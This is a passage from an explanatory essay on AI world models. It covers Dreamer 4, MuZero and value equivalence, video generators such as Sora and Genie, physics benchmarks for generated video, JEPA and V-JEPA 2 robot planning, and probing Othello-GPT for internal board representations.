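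Several design choices address the problems that Ha and Schmidhuber ran into. The researchers add a little noise to the past frames given to the model, so that it tolerates small flaws in its own output. They penalise the policy for straying far from the behaviour of the human players, which should also keep it away from situations the model hasn't learned about. They train the model's predictions on ordinary play, because training only on successful play would make it too optimistic. And the predictive part of the network receives the agent's actions but not its task, so it can't predict success merely because the agent is trying to succeed.

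They also tested the model without an agent, by having a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier Minecraft model, the player could complete only 5, and after the player had placed a few blocks, that model tended to add large structures the player hadn't built. But Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

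Another result matters for version D of the claim, which concerns what the model has to learn from. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of training video included recorded actions, the model's predictions still got 85% or 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on the measure of image quality. So the model learned most of its information about Minecraft from video alone, and needed relatively few examples with actions to connect that information to the controls.

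### MuZero and models that leave things out

Dreamer has to reconstruct what it sees, including details that don't affect the score, but DeepMind's MuZero does not. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero learned three board games and 57 Atari games without knowing the rules.

MuZero turns its past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of internal numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. Another function estimates the policy (which moves look promising) and the value (the expected future reward) from each hidden state. Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search over these predictions, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari. Training unrolls the model for five steps and penalises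 errors only in the reward, value and policy, so the hidden state need not encode the position of the pieces.

This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero, an earlier program with the rules built in, at chess and shogi, and to play slightly better at Go. MuZero's learned model also worked in much deeper searches than those used in training. With 10 seconds per move instead of about 0.1, it still played Go as well as a search that used the true rules. If the model had drifted far from the real game in ways that affected the choice of moves, it should have played worse.

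Taken literally, the transition-model definition excludes MuZero, because $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is about states of the environment and MuZero's hidden state has, in the paper's words, "no semantics of environment state attached to it". But MuZero's predictions depend on actions, and it chains them into rollouts that it uses to plan. It clearly meets Craik's requirement that an organism use the model to choose among actions. It is less clear whether the model shares the structure of the world.

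Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly what such a model has to get right. Take any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of how good it is to be there. For a policy $\pi$, a planner calculates

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

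where $A$ is an action drawn from the policy, $S'$ is the next state according to the model, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In words, this is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent ends up. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and functions, if this calculation gives the same answers in both.

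A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about the world. Let $v$ be the cell number in the corridor. Going right from cell 3 actually leads to cell 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot in place, so the expected value of $v$ is 3.8. Suppose a model predicts instead that the robot jumps straight to cell 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays put. The expected value is again 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. If this model is accurate everywhere else, it is value equivalent to the true dynamics for this $v$, even though it predicts a jump the robot cannot make. Adding one more function, equal to 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, reveals the error, because the function's true expected value is 0.8 and the model gives 0.

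Grimm and colleagues prove in general that as the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models remain value equivalent to the environment, until only the true model is left. In the corridor, if the rewards are known, two policies ("always left" and "always right") and five linearly independent functions are enough to determine every transition probability.

They argue that a model should leave things out because an agent has limited capacity. They prove that training a limited model to predict states as accurately as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also criticizes conventional training for ignoring how the agent will use the model, which may waste effort on irrelevant parts of the environment.

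The disadvantage appears when the task changes. Suppose the corridor has a lamp that switches on and off at random. A robot whose only task is to reach the charger can use a model that leaves out the lamp. If its task becomes "reach the charger while the lamp is on", it has to learn about the lamp from scratch. A robot with a full transition model that includes the lamp needs only a new reward predictor.

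It therefore seems fair to call a model like MuZero's a model of a task, which becomes a model of the world as the range of tasks widens. For a general agent, the two might be almost the same, an intuition that also lies behind the proof that general agents' policies encode transition probabilities. But no agent learns every possible task, and MuZero trained separately on each game.

Experiments don't clearly favour either kind of model. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping DreamerV3's latent representation. Its performance depended mainly on reconstructing the input and much less on predicting rewards and values, apparently because the extra detail helped it learn. DreamerV3 also beat MuZero overall on Atari with less computing power, but the results varied widely by game. In the earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, MuZero scored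 56,835 on *Alien* and DreamerV3 scored 10,977, while on *Chopper Command* MuZero scored 8,945 and DreamerV3 scored 802,698.

### How much a learned model helps

Version A of the claim, that a world model helps an agent learn faster or plan better, has good support in games and simulated control tasks. The most informative tests compare two versions of the same agent. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one, removed the search, and trained this version on only one game, *Ms. Pac-Man*. It matched the leading model-free agent, but learned much more slowly than the full MuZero and scored much lower in the end. Dreamer 4's designers tested their agent before and after it practised inside the world model. The practice made it more successful and faster, and helped most with the hardest items.

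A world model can greatly reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, DreamerV3 did better after 100 million frames than two model-free agents did after a billion, though nobody had designed those agents to learn from little data. With 200 million frames per Atari game, a version of MuZero reached a median score of 731% of a human tester's, against 431% for the best model-free agent in the comparison. Results like these don't come from the world model alone. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) reports significant gains from additions such as rewarding curiosity and replaying the most useful experiences more often.

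Agents that learn from the same amount of experience can also need different amounts of computing time. Hafner and colleagues report that PPO, their model-free comparison program, runs about ten times faster than DreamerV3 at a typical setting because it reuses experience less. A developer with a fast simulator and little computing power might reasonably choose the model-free agent. The case for a learned model is strongest when real experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect.

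The evidence on planning is more mixed. MuZero played Go much better when it had more time to search. On Atari, its scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. It did well even with a single simulation, which meant relying on its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate on Atari, and that the policy had already gained the benefits of search during training. DreamerV3 doesn't search at all when it acts. In these fast-moving games, the model is most useful for training the policy.

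Almost all of this evidence comes from environments with fixed rules and a clear score, and most of them are simulations, where experience is easy to collect. Robots would benefit more from a model that reduces the experience they need, but the evidence for them is thinner. *DreamerNav* cites real-world deployments as support for the approach. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also trained Dreamer 4's model on recordings of real robots, and people could then steer a robot simulated by the model as it picked up objects and flipped over a bowl. Because humans chose the actions, this tested the model's predictions but not whether a policy trained inside the model would work on a real robot.

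## World models as video generators, 3D scenes and abstract predictors

Dreamer's latent representation has to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, while MuZero's only has to predict what matters for the score. Companies that train world models on video face a similar choice. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and World Labs build generative world simulators that output videos or 3D scenes. LeCun instead wants a system to predict only an abstract description of what comes next, and to plan with it.

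### How a video generator becomes interactive

OpenAI's Sora, announced in February 2024, could generate up to a minute of video from a written prompt. One network compresses video into a latent representation, which is cut into small patches that each cover part of the image for a short time. A second network, called a *diffusion model*, learns to remove noise from these patches. To make a clip, it starts with pure noise and cleans it up step by step, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

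OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) explains why the company considered Sora more than a video generator. OpenAI hadn't given Sora any rules about space or objects, but when the camera moved, people and scenery shifted as they would in three dimensions, and objects often persisted while hidden. In a video of someone painting, the strokes stayed on the canvas. OpenAI attributed these abilities to scale and called further scaling a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. It also reported that glass didn't shatter properly and that food didn't always change when someone ate it.

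Sora learned the probability of a whole clip given a prompt, $p(x_{1:T} \mid \text{prompt})$, where $x_{1:T}$ are the frames. An agent needs a transition model, which gives the probability of the next frame given the frames and actions so far, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$. Even a flawless Sora would not have been one. Someone could ask it for a video of the corridor robot going right, but couldn't make the robot turn around halfway through.

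To become interactive, a generator has to produce its frames in order and accept an action before each one, but videos on the internet don't record which buttons the player pressed. *Genie* (Bruce et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, inferred the actions from about 30,000 hours of video of platform games. One network summarised the change between successive frames with one of only eight codes, and another predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Eight codes are too few to describe a picture, so they mostly came to stand for what the player had done, such as jumping or moving left. A person could then play by choosing the codes.

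*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a much more general successor. Genie 3 generates a world from a text prompt, and a user can move through it at 24 frames a second. The model therefore has about 42 milliseconds per frame to account for the user's latest input and a growing history. The user can also type in an event, such as a change of weather.

DeepMind tested Genie 3 with SIMA, its agent for 3D virtual worlds. The researchers gave SIMA a goal, SIMA sent movement commands, and Genie 3 generated the results without receiving the goal. This is action-conditioned prediction, but with a narrow range of actions. Events typed in by a user can change the world far more than the agent's commands can, but an agent can't learn the effects of its actions from events it doesn't cause.

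Google announced Genie 4 in late October 2026, adding sound for the first time, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a robotics experiment in which a Gemini language model writes a plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the video. This is a doubtful test of whether the plan would work, because a caption like "the arm lifts the plate" describes success, and the generator may simply draw what the caption describes.

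OpenAI had seen that problem in video generators. *Sora 2 is here*, from September 2025, calls earlier models "overoptimistic" because they distort reality to satisfy the prompt. If a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might jump to the hoop. OpenAI said that in Sora 2 the ball rebounds off the backboard, and that a useful simulator must be able to model failure. OpenAI ended the Sora product in April 2026. Dreamer 4 addresses the problem more directly by hiding the task from the predictive part of the network.

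### What remains when the camera looks away

To keep track of the state, a generator has to retain what the camera can't see. The simplest test is to look away and look back. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft that generated each frame from the one before, failed this test. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, notes that whenever the player looked straight up or down, Oasis lost the location and produced a new world.

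Sora's mistakes were less obvious. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes a clip of two pirate ships fighting inside a cup. The camera moves until the cup's rim is out of frame, and then the rim rises out of the waves.

Genie 3 can keep a scene consistent with what it showed up to a minute earlier. In one example, the trees beside a building look the same after going out of view and coming back. The model has no built-in map, so it must have learned to use its earlier frames for this. Genie 4 looks more realistic, but Google DeepMind warns that details and hidden objects still drift, especially in longer sessions or after several complicated prompts. Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3.

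World Labs took a different approach with Marble, which turns text, photographs, video or a rough 3D layout into an explicit 3D scene (*Marble*, 2025). Users can export the scene as a mesh of triangles or as *Gaussian splats*, which are many semitransparent particles positioned in space. Ordinary graphics software then draws the view from wherever the camera is. A chair behind the viewer stays where it was because its particles are still in the file. When World Labs introduced a preview of Marble in *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds*, it promised that users could explore for as long as they liked with "no morphing".

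However, the file stores where things are, not how they move. A ball that rolls behind a wall should come out on the other side, but nothing in a static scene makes it roll. Marble can export simplified meshes for a physics engine, which will move the ball, but then the engine's programmers have supplied the laws of motion. In its announcement, World Labs described interaction with generated worlds as an opportunity for future models.

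Jeff Hawke of Odyssey, a company that builds interactive generators, argues in *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)* (Hawke, 2026) that systems like World Labs' learn how the world appears but do not model its dynamics. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) classes the interactive generator Genie 3, along with the company's own real-time model RTFM, as a renderer with no explicit understanding of 3D structure. Both companies are criticizing a competitor's product, but both criticisms seem right.

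Atlas, which World Labs released in September 2026, combines the two approaches. It generates images one after another, as Genie does, but every image in its context has a camera position in 3D space, and it can also output explicit 3D. In World Labs' own tests, Atlas received between 75% and 94% of votes against each of five video models for following a planned camera path, although the other models received the path only as a written description. Its average error in reconstructing 3D scenes was 25.3, against 28.7 for the best specialised model. These tests measure appearance and geometry, not whether Atlas can predict what happens when someone knocks over a vase. According to World Labs' *Research & Insights*, a version of Atlas that people can explore in real time followed in November.

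### Whether generators learn physics

A video can look realistic and still be a wrong prediction. A stick-figure animation would be good enough for planning if it showed a cup in the correct place at every moment. Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *WorldFoundry* that visual plausibility is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a model maintains a persistent state, because it reflects only the part of the system that draws the picture.

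*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang et al., 2024) trains diffusion models on simulated videos of simple shapes that obey a known law, so that physical accuracy can be measured exactly. The shapes move steadily in a straight line, collide perfectly elastically, or follow the curved path of a thrown ball. Each model receives the first few frames, which are enough to determine the rest, and generates the others. The paper then compares the speed of the balls in the generated video with the speed the law requires.

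When the sizes and speeds were within the range of the training videos, the errors were small and shrank with larger models and more data. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times larger, and neither a larger model nor more data fixed them. A model that had learned the rule "keep moving at the same speed" would have predicted the motion of a faster ball accurately too.

The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Every scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, and Kang and colleagues kept ten of these for testing. When they trained a model on only six combinations, human judges found something physically wrong in 67% of its test videos. With 60 combinations, this fell to 10%. So more varied training scenes help a generator, as long as each new scene consists of parts that appeared in training.

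Further tests suggested how the models were extrapolating. After training on slow balls and fast balls, a model shown a ball of medium speed tended to make it slow or fast. After training on balls of one colour and squares of another, it turned a ball with the squares' colour into a square. The models seemed to extrapolate from the most similar training example, with colour mattering most to similarity, then size, speed and lastly shape. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation. This inductive bias is poor for physics, though it suits video production, where a change of colour would be very noticeable.

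These were small models trained on toy videos. A system trained on a large share of the internet's video has examples of many more speeds and shapes, so fewer situations will fall outside its training data. It is harder to test whether the system also learns rules that hold outside that data, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what the data includes.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models on real events. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios, such as a ball rolling into an object or liquid pouring into a glass. Each was filmed twice from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. A model gets the first three seconds, or only their last frame if it can't take video as input, and generates the next five. The score depends on whether things move in the right places, at the right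 times and by the right amount. Because a real event varies each time it is repeated, a score of 100% means the generated video matches the real one as closely as the two takes match each other.

None of the models scored above 30%. Sora scored lowest, at 10%, although its videos looked the most real. A multimodal language model asked which of two videos was generated correctly identified Sora's only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the models, there was no significant correlation between how real the videos looked and how accurately the models predicted.

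Sora was at a disadvantage because it worked from a single frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. A few months later, the company Sand AI reported that its model MAGI-1 scored about 30% when it started from one frame and 56% when given the preceding video. So some of what looked like ignorance of physics in the first test was due to missing information about the state of the scene. But 56% is far below the agreement between two filmings of the same event.

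For agents, it matters more whether a generator's predictions help them succeed at their tasks. *World-in-World* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested this by having agents use video generators to choose actions, then scoring the agents on their tasks. Better-looking video did not reliably lead to more success, and how accurately the generator responded to the agent's actions mattered more. Further training on records of actions and their results also helped more than switching to a stronger video generator. By November 2026, the WorldFoundry catalogue listed 74 benchmarks for generative models, and Tian and colleagues reported that, on recent ones, models repeatedly produce plausible video without maintaining a persistent state.

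### Predicting a representation instead

LeCun thinks generating video is the wrong goal, however good the results become. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report on his September 2026 keynote at a computer vision conference, gives his example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame contains no information about either.

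When several outcomes are possible, a model trained to minimise the average error in each pixel will predict a blur of them all. Diffusion models avoid the blur by producing one possibility at a time. But to do this well, they have to learn how likely every arrangement of shadows or leaves is, which takes capacity that could go toward predicting what matters.

Predictable details can be a distraction too. Suppose a camera image of the corridor has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the robot covers 40 of them. Drawing the robot in the wrong cell makes 80 pixels wrong, 40 where it should be and 40 where it shouldn't, for a total squared error of at most 80. Suppose also that the daylight shifts slowly and changes every pixel by 0.1. Ignoring the shift gives a total squared error of 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. A model that could learn only one of the two would have a lower error if it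 learned the daylight, though only the robot's position matters for reaching the charger.

*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) adds that text has less of this problem because language is already a compressed description. This explains how LeCun can accept that predicting the next token works well for language and still reject predicting the next frame.

His alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. It has three parts. The *encoder* $E$ turns the visible part of the input, $x$, into a latent representation. The *target encoder* $\bar{E}$ does the same for the part to be predicted, $y$, which may be a hidden region of an image or a later moment in a video. The *predictor* $P$ receives the representation of $x$ and some extra information $c$, such as which region to predict or which action the agent took, and predicts the representation of $y$. Training reduces the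 difference between the two:

$$L = \left\lVert\, P\big(E(x),\, c\big) - \bar{E}(y) \,\right\rVert$$

This formula doesn't include pixels, so if the encoder omits the flickering of the leaves, the predictor doesn't have to predict it.

But the encoder could leave out everything. Suppose both encoders turn every image of the corridor into the same two numbers, (0, 0). The predictor can then output (0, 0) every time, and the loss is zero even though the system has learned nothing, since a probe could not recover the robot's cell from its representation. Researchers call this *collapse*. A generator can't collapse in this way, because no decoder could rebuild different images from identical numbers.

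The usual way to prevent collapse is to treat the two encoders differently. Training adjusts $E$ and $P$ to reduce the loss but doesn't adjust $\bar{E}$ directly. Instead, $\bar{E}$ slowly follows $E$: after each step, each of its parameters $\bar{\theta}$ becomes

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow m\,\bar{\theta} + (1 - m)\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the matching parameter of $E$ and $m$ is close to 1. With $m = 0.999$, the target encoder moves a thousandth of the way at each step. The system therefore can't immediately make the targets easier in order to lower its loss. The collapsed solution still has a loss of zero, though, and the method only makes training unlikely to reach it.

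Other methods prevent collapse by changing the loss. VICReg, which LeCun developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce, adds one penalty when any number in the representation varies too little between inputs, and another when different numbers carry the same information. LeJEPA, published in 2025 by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, requires the representations of many inputs to form an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a round cloud that is densest at its center. It checks this by projecting the cloud onto random directions and comparing each projection with a bell curve. If the representations were identical, they would form a single point, and its projections would not match the curve.

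These methods all make the representation vary, but none can ensure that it varies with the right things. An encoder could pass the LeJEPA check by encoding irrelevant details, such as the pattern of the wallpaper.

### V-JEPA 2 and its successors

The most thorough public test of the design for acting in the physical world is V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta described in June 2025, when LeCun still worked there. They first trained a network with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including the arm's movements. The new predictor gives the representation of the next frame for any movement the arm might make, so it is a transition model.

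To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal as a representation. It samples several hundred movements, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each predicted representation is from the goal's. It then samples again near the best candidates and repeats this several times. This is model predictive control applied to latent representations, so the arm makes only the first movement before the system plans again.

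Assran and colleagues tested it without further training on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model-free system that learned by imitating demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
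| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The tasks were simple, with about 20 attempts at each. For the longest ones, which involved picking up and placing an object, the system received pictures of intermediate goals, so it didn't have to work out that it should grasp the object first. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. But the system used only 62 hours of robot data and learned most of what it knew about the physical world from watching video, which is encouraging for version D of the claim.

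The same study comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. In one of the laboratories, the researchers planned the robot arm's movements with Cosmos, a video generator from the chipmaker Nvidia, after training it further on robot recordings. Cosmos took about four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. With Cosmos, the arm reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never picked up an object and placed it. The comparison isn't entirely fair to generators, because Cosmos was so slow that the researchers tested only a tenth as many candidate movements with it. But a robot does have to act in a reasonable time. Generators have also become much faster since, as Genie shows.

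The evidence on intuitive physics also favours JEPA to some extent. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) adapted a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. It tested the first V-JEPA on pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible (for example, because an object vanished behind a screen), and used the model's prediction error as a measure of surprise. On IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. A model trained to fill in missing pixels and several multimodal language models did little better than chance.

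V-JEPA scored only 66% and 62% on two other sets of videos. On *IntPhys 2* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark from Meta with more complex scenes, most models performed at chance, while people were right nearly every time. The pixel-filling model in the first study was also much weaker than a modern video generator, so its failure doesn't show that generators in general can't detect impossible events.

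In 2026 researchers worked mainly on making these systems faster and more reliable. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the encoder, the predictor and a policy together, and uses the Gaussian constraint to prevent collapse. The model can act directly from its policy or first use its predictions to test possible actions. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it planned 32 times faster and raised the success rate of planning from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

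Driving is a harder setting because a car has little time to plan. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) tested existing JEPA world models and found that the accurate ones were too slow and the fast ones weren't good enough to plan with. A more compressed version ran about 100 times faster and could compare 256 possible paths in 0.8 seconds. With goals 20 metres away on average, it came within 4 metres, or 2.8 metres when it compared 8,192 paths. The goal in each test was a real image of where the car later was, which a car on the road would not have.

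LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has added little to the public evidence. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, names AMI Labs as a leading example of secrecy in the field. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) covers May preprints from LeCun's circle that support predicting representations but find current models brittle.

### What an abstract predictor can lose

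The phrase "predicting pixels" is slightly misleading, because Sora also works in a compressed latent representation. Unlike a JEPA's, Sora's representation has to let a decoder rebuild the picture. The dispute is over whether that requirement wastes capacity or is a useful safeguard.

Defenders of generators can point out that anyone can check the output. A person playing inside Dreamer 4's model could see inventory items change for no reason, whereas a similar mistake in a JEPA would be a small change in a long list of numbers. Generated video can also train other agents. SIMA could act in Genie 3's worlds because it receives images there, as it does in a video game. An agent that practised inside a JEPA would have to use that JEPA's representation.

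However, a world model can be inspected even if it isn't a generator. Assran and colleagues trained a separate decoder afterward to visualize V-JEPA 2's predictions, without letting it influence the representation. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) takes a similar middle position, agreeing that exact pixels should not be the ultimate goal but treating reconstruction as a good way to find out what a representation has failed to preserve.

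An abstract predictor can discard important information. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Sobal and colleagues, including LeCun, trained JEPAs and a reconstructing model on videos of a moving dot against a noisy background, then tested whether a probe could recover the dot's position from what the models had encoded. When the noise changed in every frame, the JEPAs did at least as well as the reconstructing model, consistent with LeCun's argument. When the noise stayed the same throughout a video, the JEPAs failed. A fixed background is the easiest thing to predict and differs between videos, so an encoder can avoid collapse by representing the background while ignoring the dot.

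His argument is therefore strong for details that nobody can predict, but nothing built into a JEPA makes it favor a moving dot over a predictable background. Reconstruction protects small objects to some extent, because leaving them out causes an error. Reconstruction was also the most useful training signal in DreamerV3. LeWAM's encoder also has to support a policy, so training on actions pushes it to keep whatever affects the choice of movement. But as with MuZero, what the model keeps depends on its training tasks, and the details a general agent will need for a new task can't be known in advance.

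## World models as representations found inside a network

Sobal and colleagues used a probe to check whether their JEPAs tracked a moving dot. Other researchers use probes to look for world models in the sense of internal representations of the world, especially in language models. They search a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, for a readable description of the situation the text is about.

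Suppose a network has learned from logs that list the corridor robot's moves and wall readings but never its cell. A linear probe scores each cell with a weighted sum of the network's activations and outputs the cell with the highest score. A researcher sets the weights using log entries for which she knows the true cell, then tests the probe on new entries. The probe has to be simple because a large neural network could compute the cell from activations that only record the moves, so its success would reveal little about the network under study.

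### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each disc placed must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and a list of moves doesn't record these changes.

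Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data did not include the rules or any indication that there was a board or that some squares were neighbours.

On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games did worse, at 5.17%. To test whether the network was memorising games, the researchers trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on sequences the network had never seen was still only 0.02%.

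They then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the labels wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, a two-layer neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the trained network's best layer, but about 25% wrong on the untrained network. So training had made the board recoverable from the network's activations, though apparently not by taking a weighted sum of them.

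An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues tested this with an *intervention*. If the probe read square E6 as white, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until it read black, repeated this in the later layers, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the board, it should then predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. Over 1,000 such cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 when the original predictions were scored against the altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, using boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06, which memory of similar games can't easily explain.

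*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for these labels was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with 75% for one trained to predict black and white. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour.

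The simpler encoding also made intervention simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations $x$ at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. With this change, the predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 for the unaltered predictions. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave an average of 0.02 errors.

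Othello-GPT seems to rely heavily on local rules to work out the state of the board. A person would update the board after every move, but the network can't use one layer per move, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. One neuron responds when the latest move was A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Its rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result. About 600 other neurons each detect patterns that make one particular move legal. A more general method could operate alongside these rules, but nobody has found one.

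Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe can recover the whole board. Late in the game, more of the empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the board in these positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The network apparently uses both the board and the shortcuts. The experiments give strong evidence that an internal world representation can form without explicit training for it, and weaker evidence that this representation is the main reason the network plays well.

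### A definition based on probes

Three of the Othello researchers later turned the method into a definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a network's calculation as a chain of maps:

$$W \xrightarrow{\;\alpha\;} X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} Z \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} Y$$

Their main example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The world $W$ contains the reviewers and their feelings. The observation function $\alpha$, the process of writing and collecting reviews, produces the text, which is the data $X$. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the text into activations $Z$, and the rest, $f_2$, turns those into the output $Y$, a prediction of the next character. Radford and colleagues found that one neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative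 as accurately as the best methods of the time.

Two more maps lead to $M$, a simplified model of the world, which here is just the writer's sentiment. One of them, $g$, goes from the activations to $M$ and consists of reading off that one neuron. The other, $\varphi_1$, goes directly from the world to $M$, and in practice it is a person labelling the sentiment. The activations contain a world model if the two routes agree, at least approximately:

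$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ must be simple, since otherwise almost anything would qualify. For $g$, "simple" usually means linear. For $\varphi_1$ it often means only that a person can describe the function, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg admit that this is vague.

A network can meet this basic definition for uninteresting reasons, so the full definition adds further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can extract it from the input. If adding up the positive and negative words in a review predicted its sentiment as well as the neuron does, finding the neuron would reveal nothing about what the network had learned. In Othello, whether a square is occupied fails this test because it can be calculated from a weighted sum over the moves so far. The colours of the discs generally can't be calculated that way.

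A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can extract it from the output either. This excludes networks whose task requires them to compute the property, such as one trained to label reviews as positive or negative, which has to represent sentiment somewhere. By contrast, the network that predicts the next character of a review outputs only that character, which doesn't directly reveal the writer's mood.

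The *causal* condition excludes representations that the rest of the network ignores. A network has thousands of activations, so researchers can easily find a weighted sum of them that tracks some fact about the world, even if that sum never affects the output. Formally, it must be possible to predict some aspect $A$ of the output from $M$ alone. For the sentiment neuron, $A$ is the sentiment of the text as people judge it. When Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at 0, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at 1, it wrote positive text. The neuron doesn't determine which character comes next, so the model isn't *causally complete*. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect to find complete models only in networks for artificial tasks, not in a system like ChatGPT. They also note that one later paper questioned how much the sentiment neuron matters to the network's predictions.

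The last term, *local*, describes a world model whose maps agree only for part of the world. For example, the sentiment neuron might work for product reviews but mean nothing in a chemistry textbook. Calling a model local is mainly a way to avoid claiming more than the tested cases support. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

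The definition is about how a network works, not how well it performs. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but people who use this definition think it would be unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. The table stores each answer separately, so a probe trained on half of its entries would be useless for the other half. Someone who cares only about correct predictions may find this distinction unimportant, but it starts to matter when a move sequence isn't in the table. Othello has far too many games for a table to hold them all. A separate, behavioural test is whether a network treats two move sequences alike when they lead to the same board.

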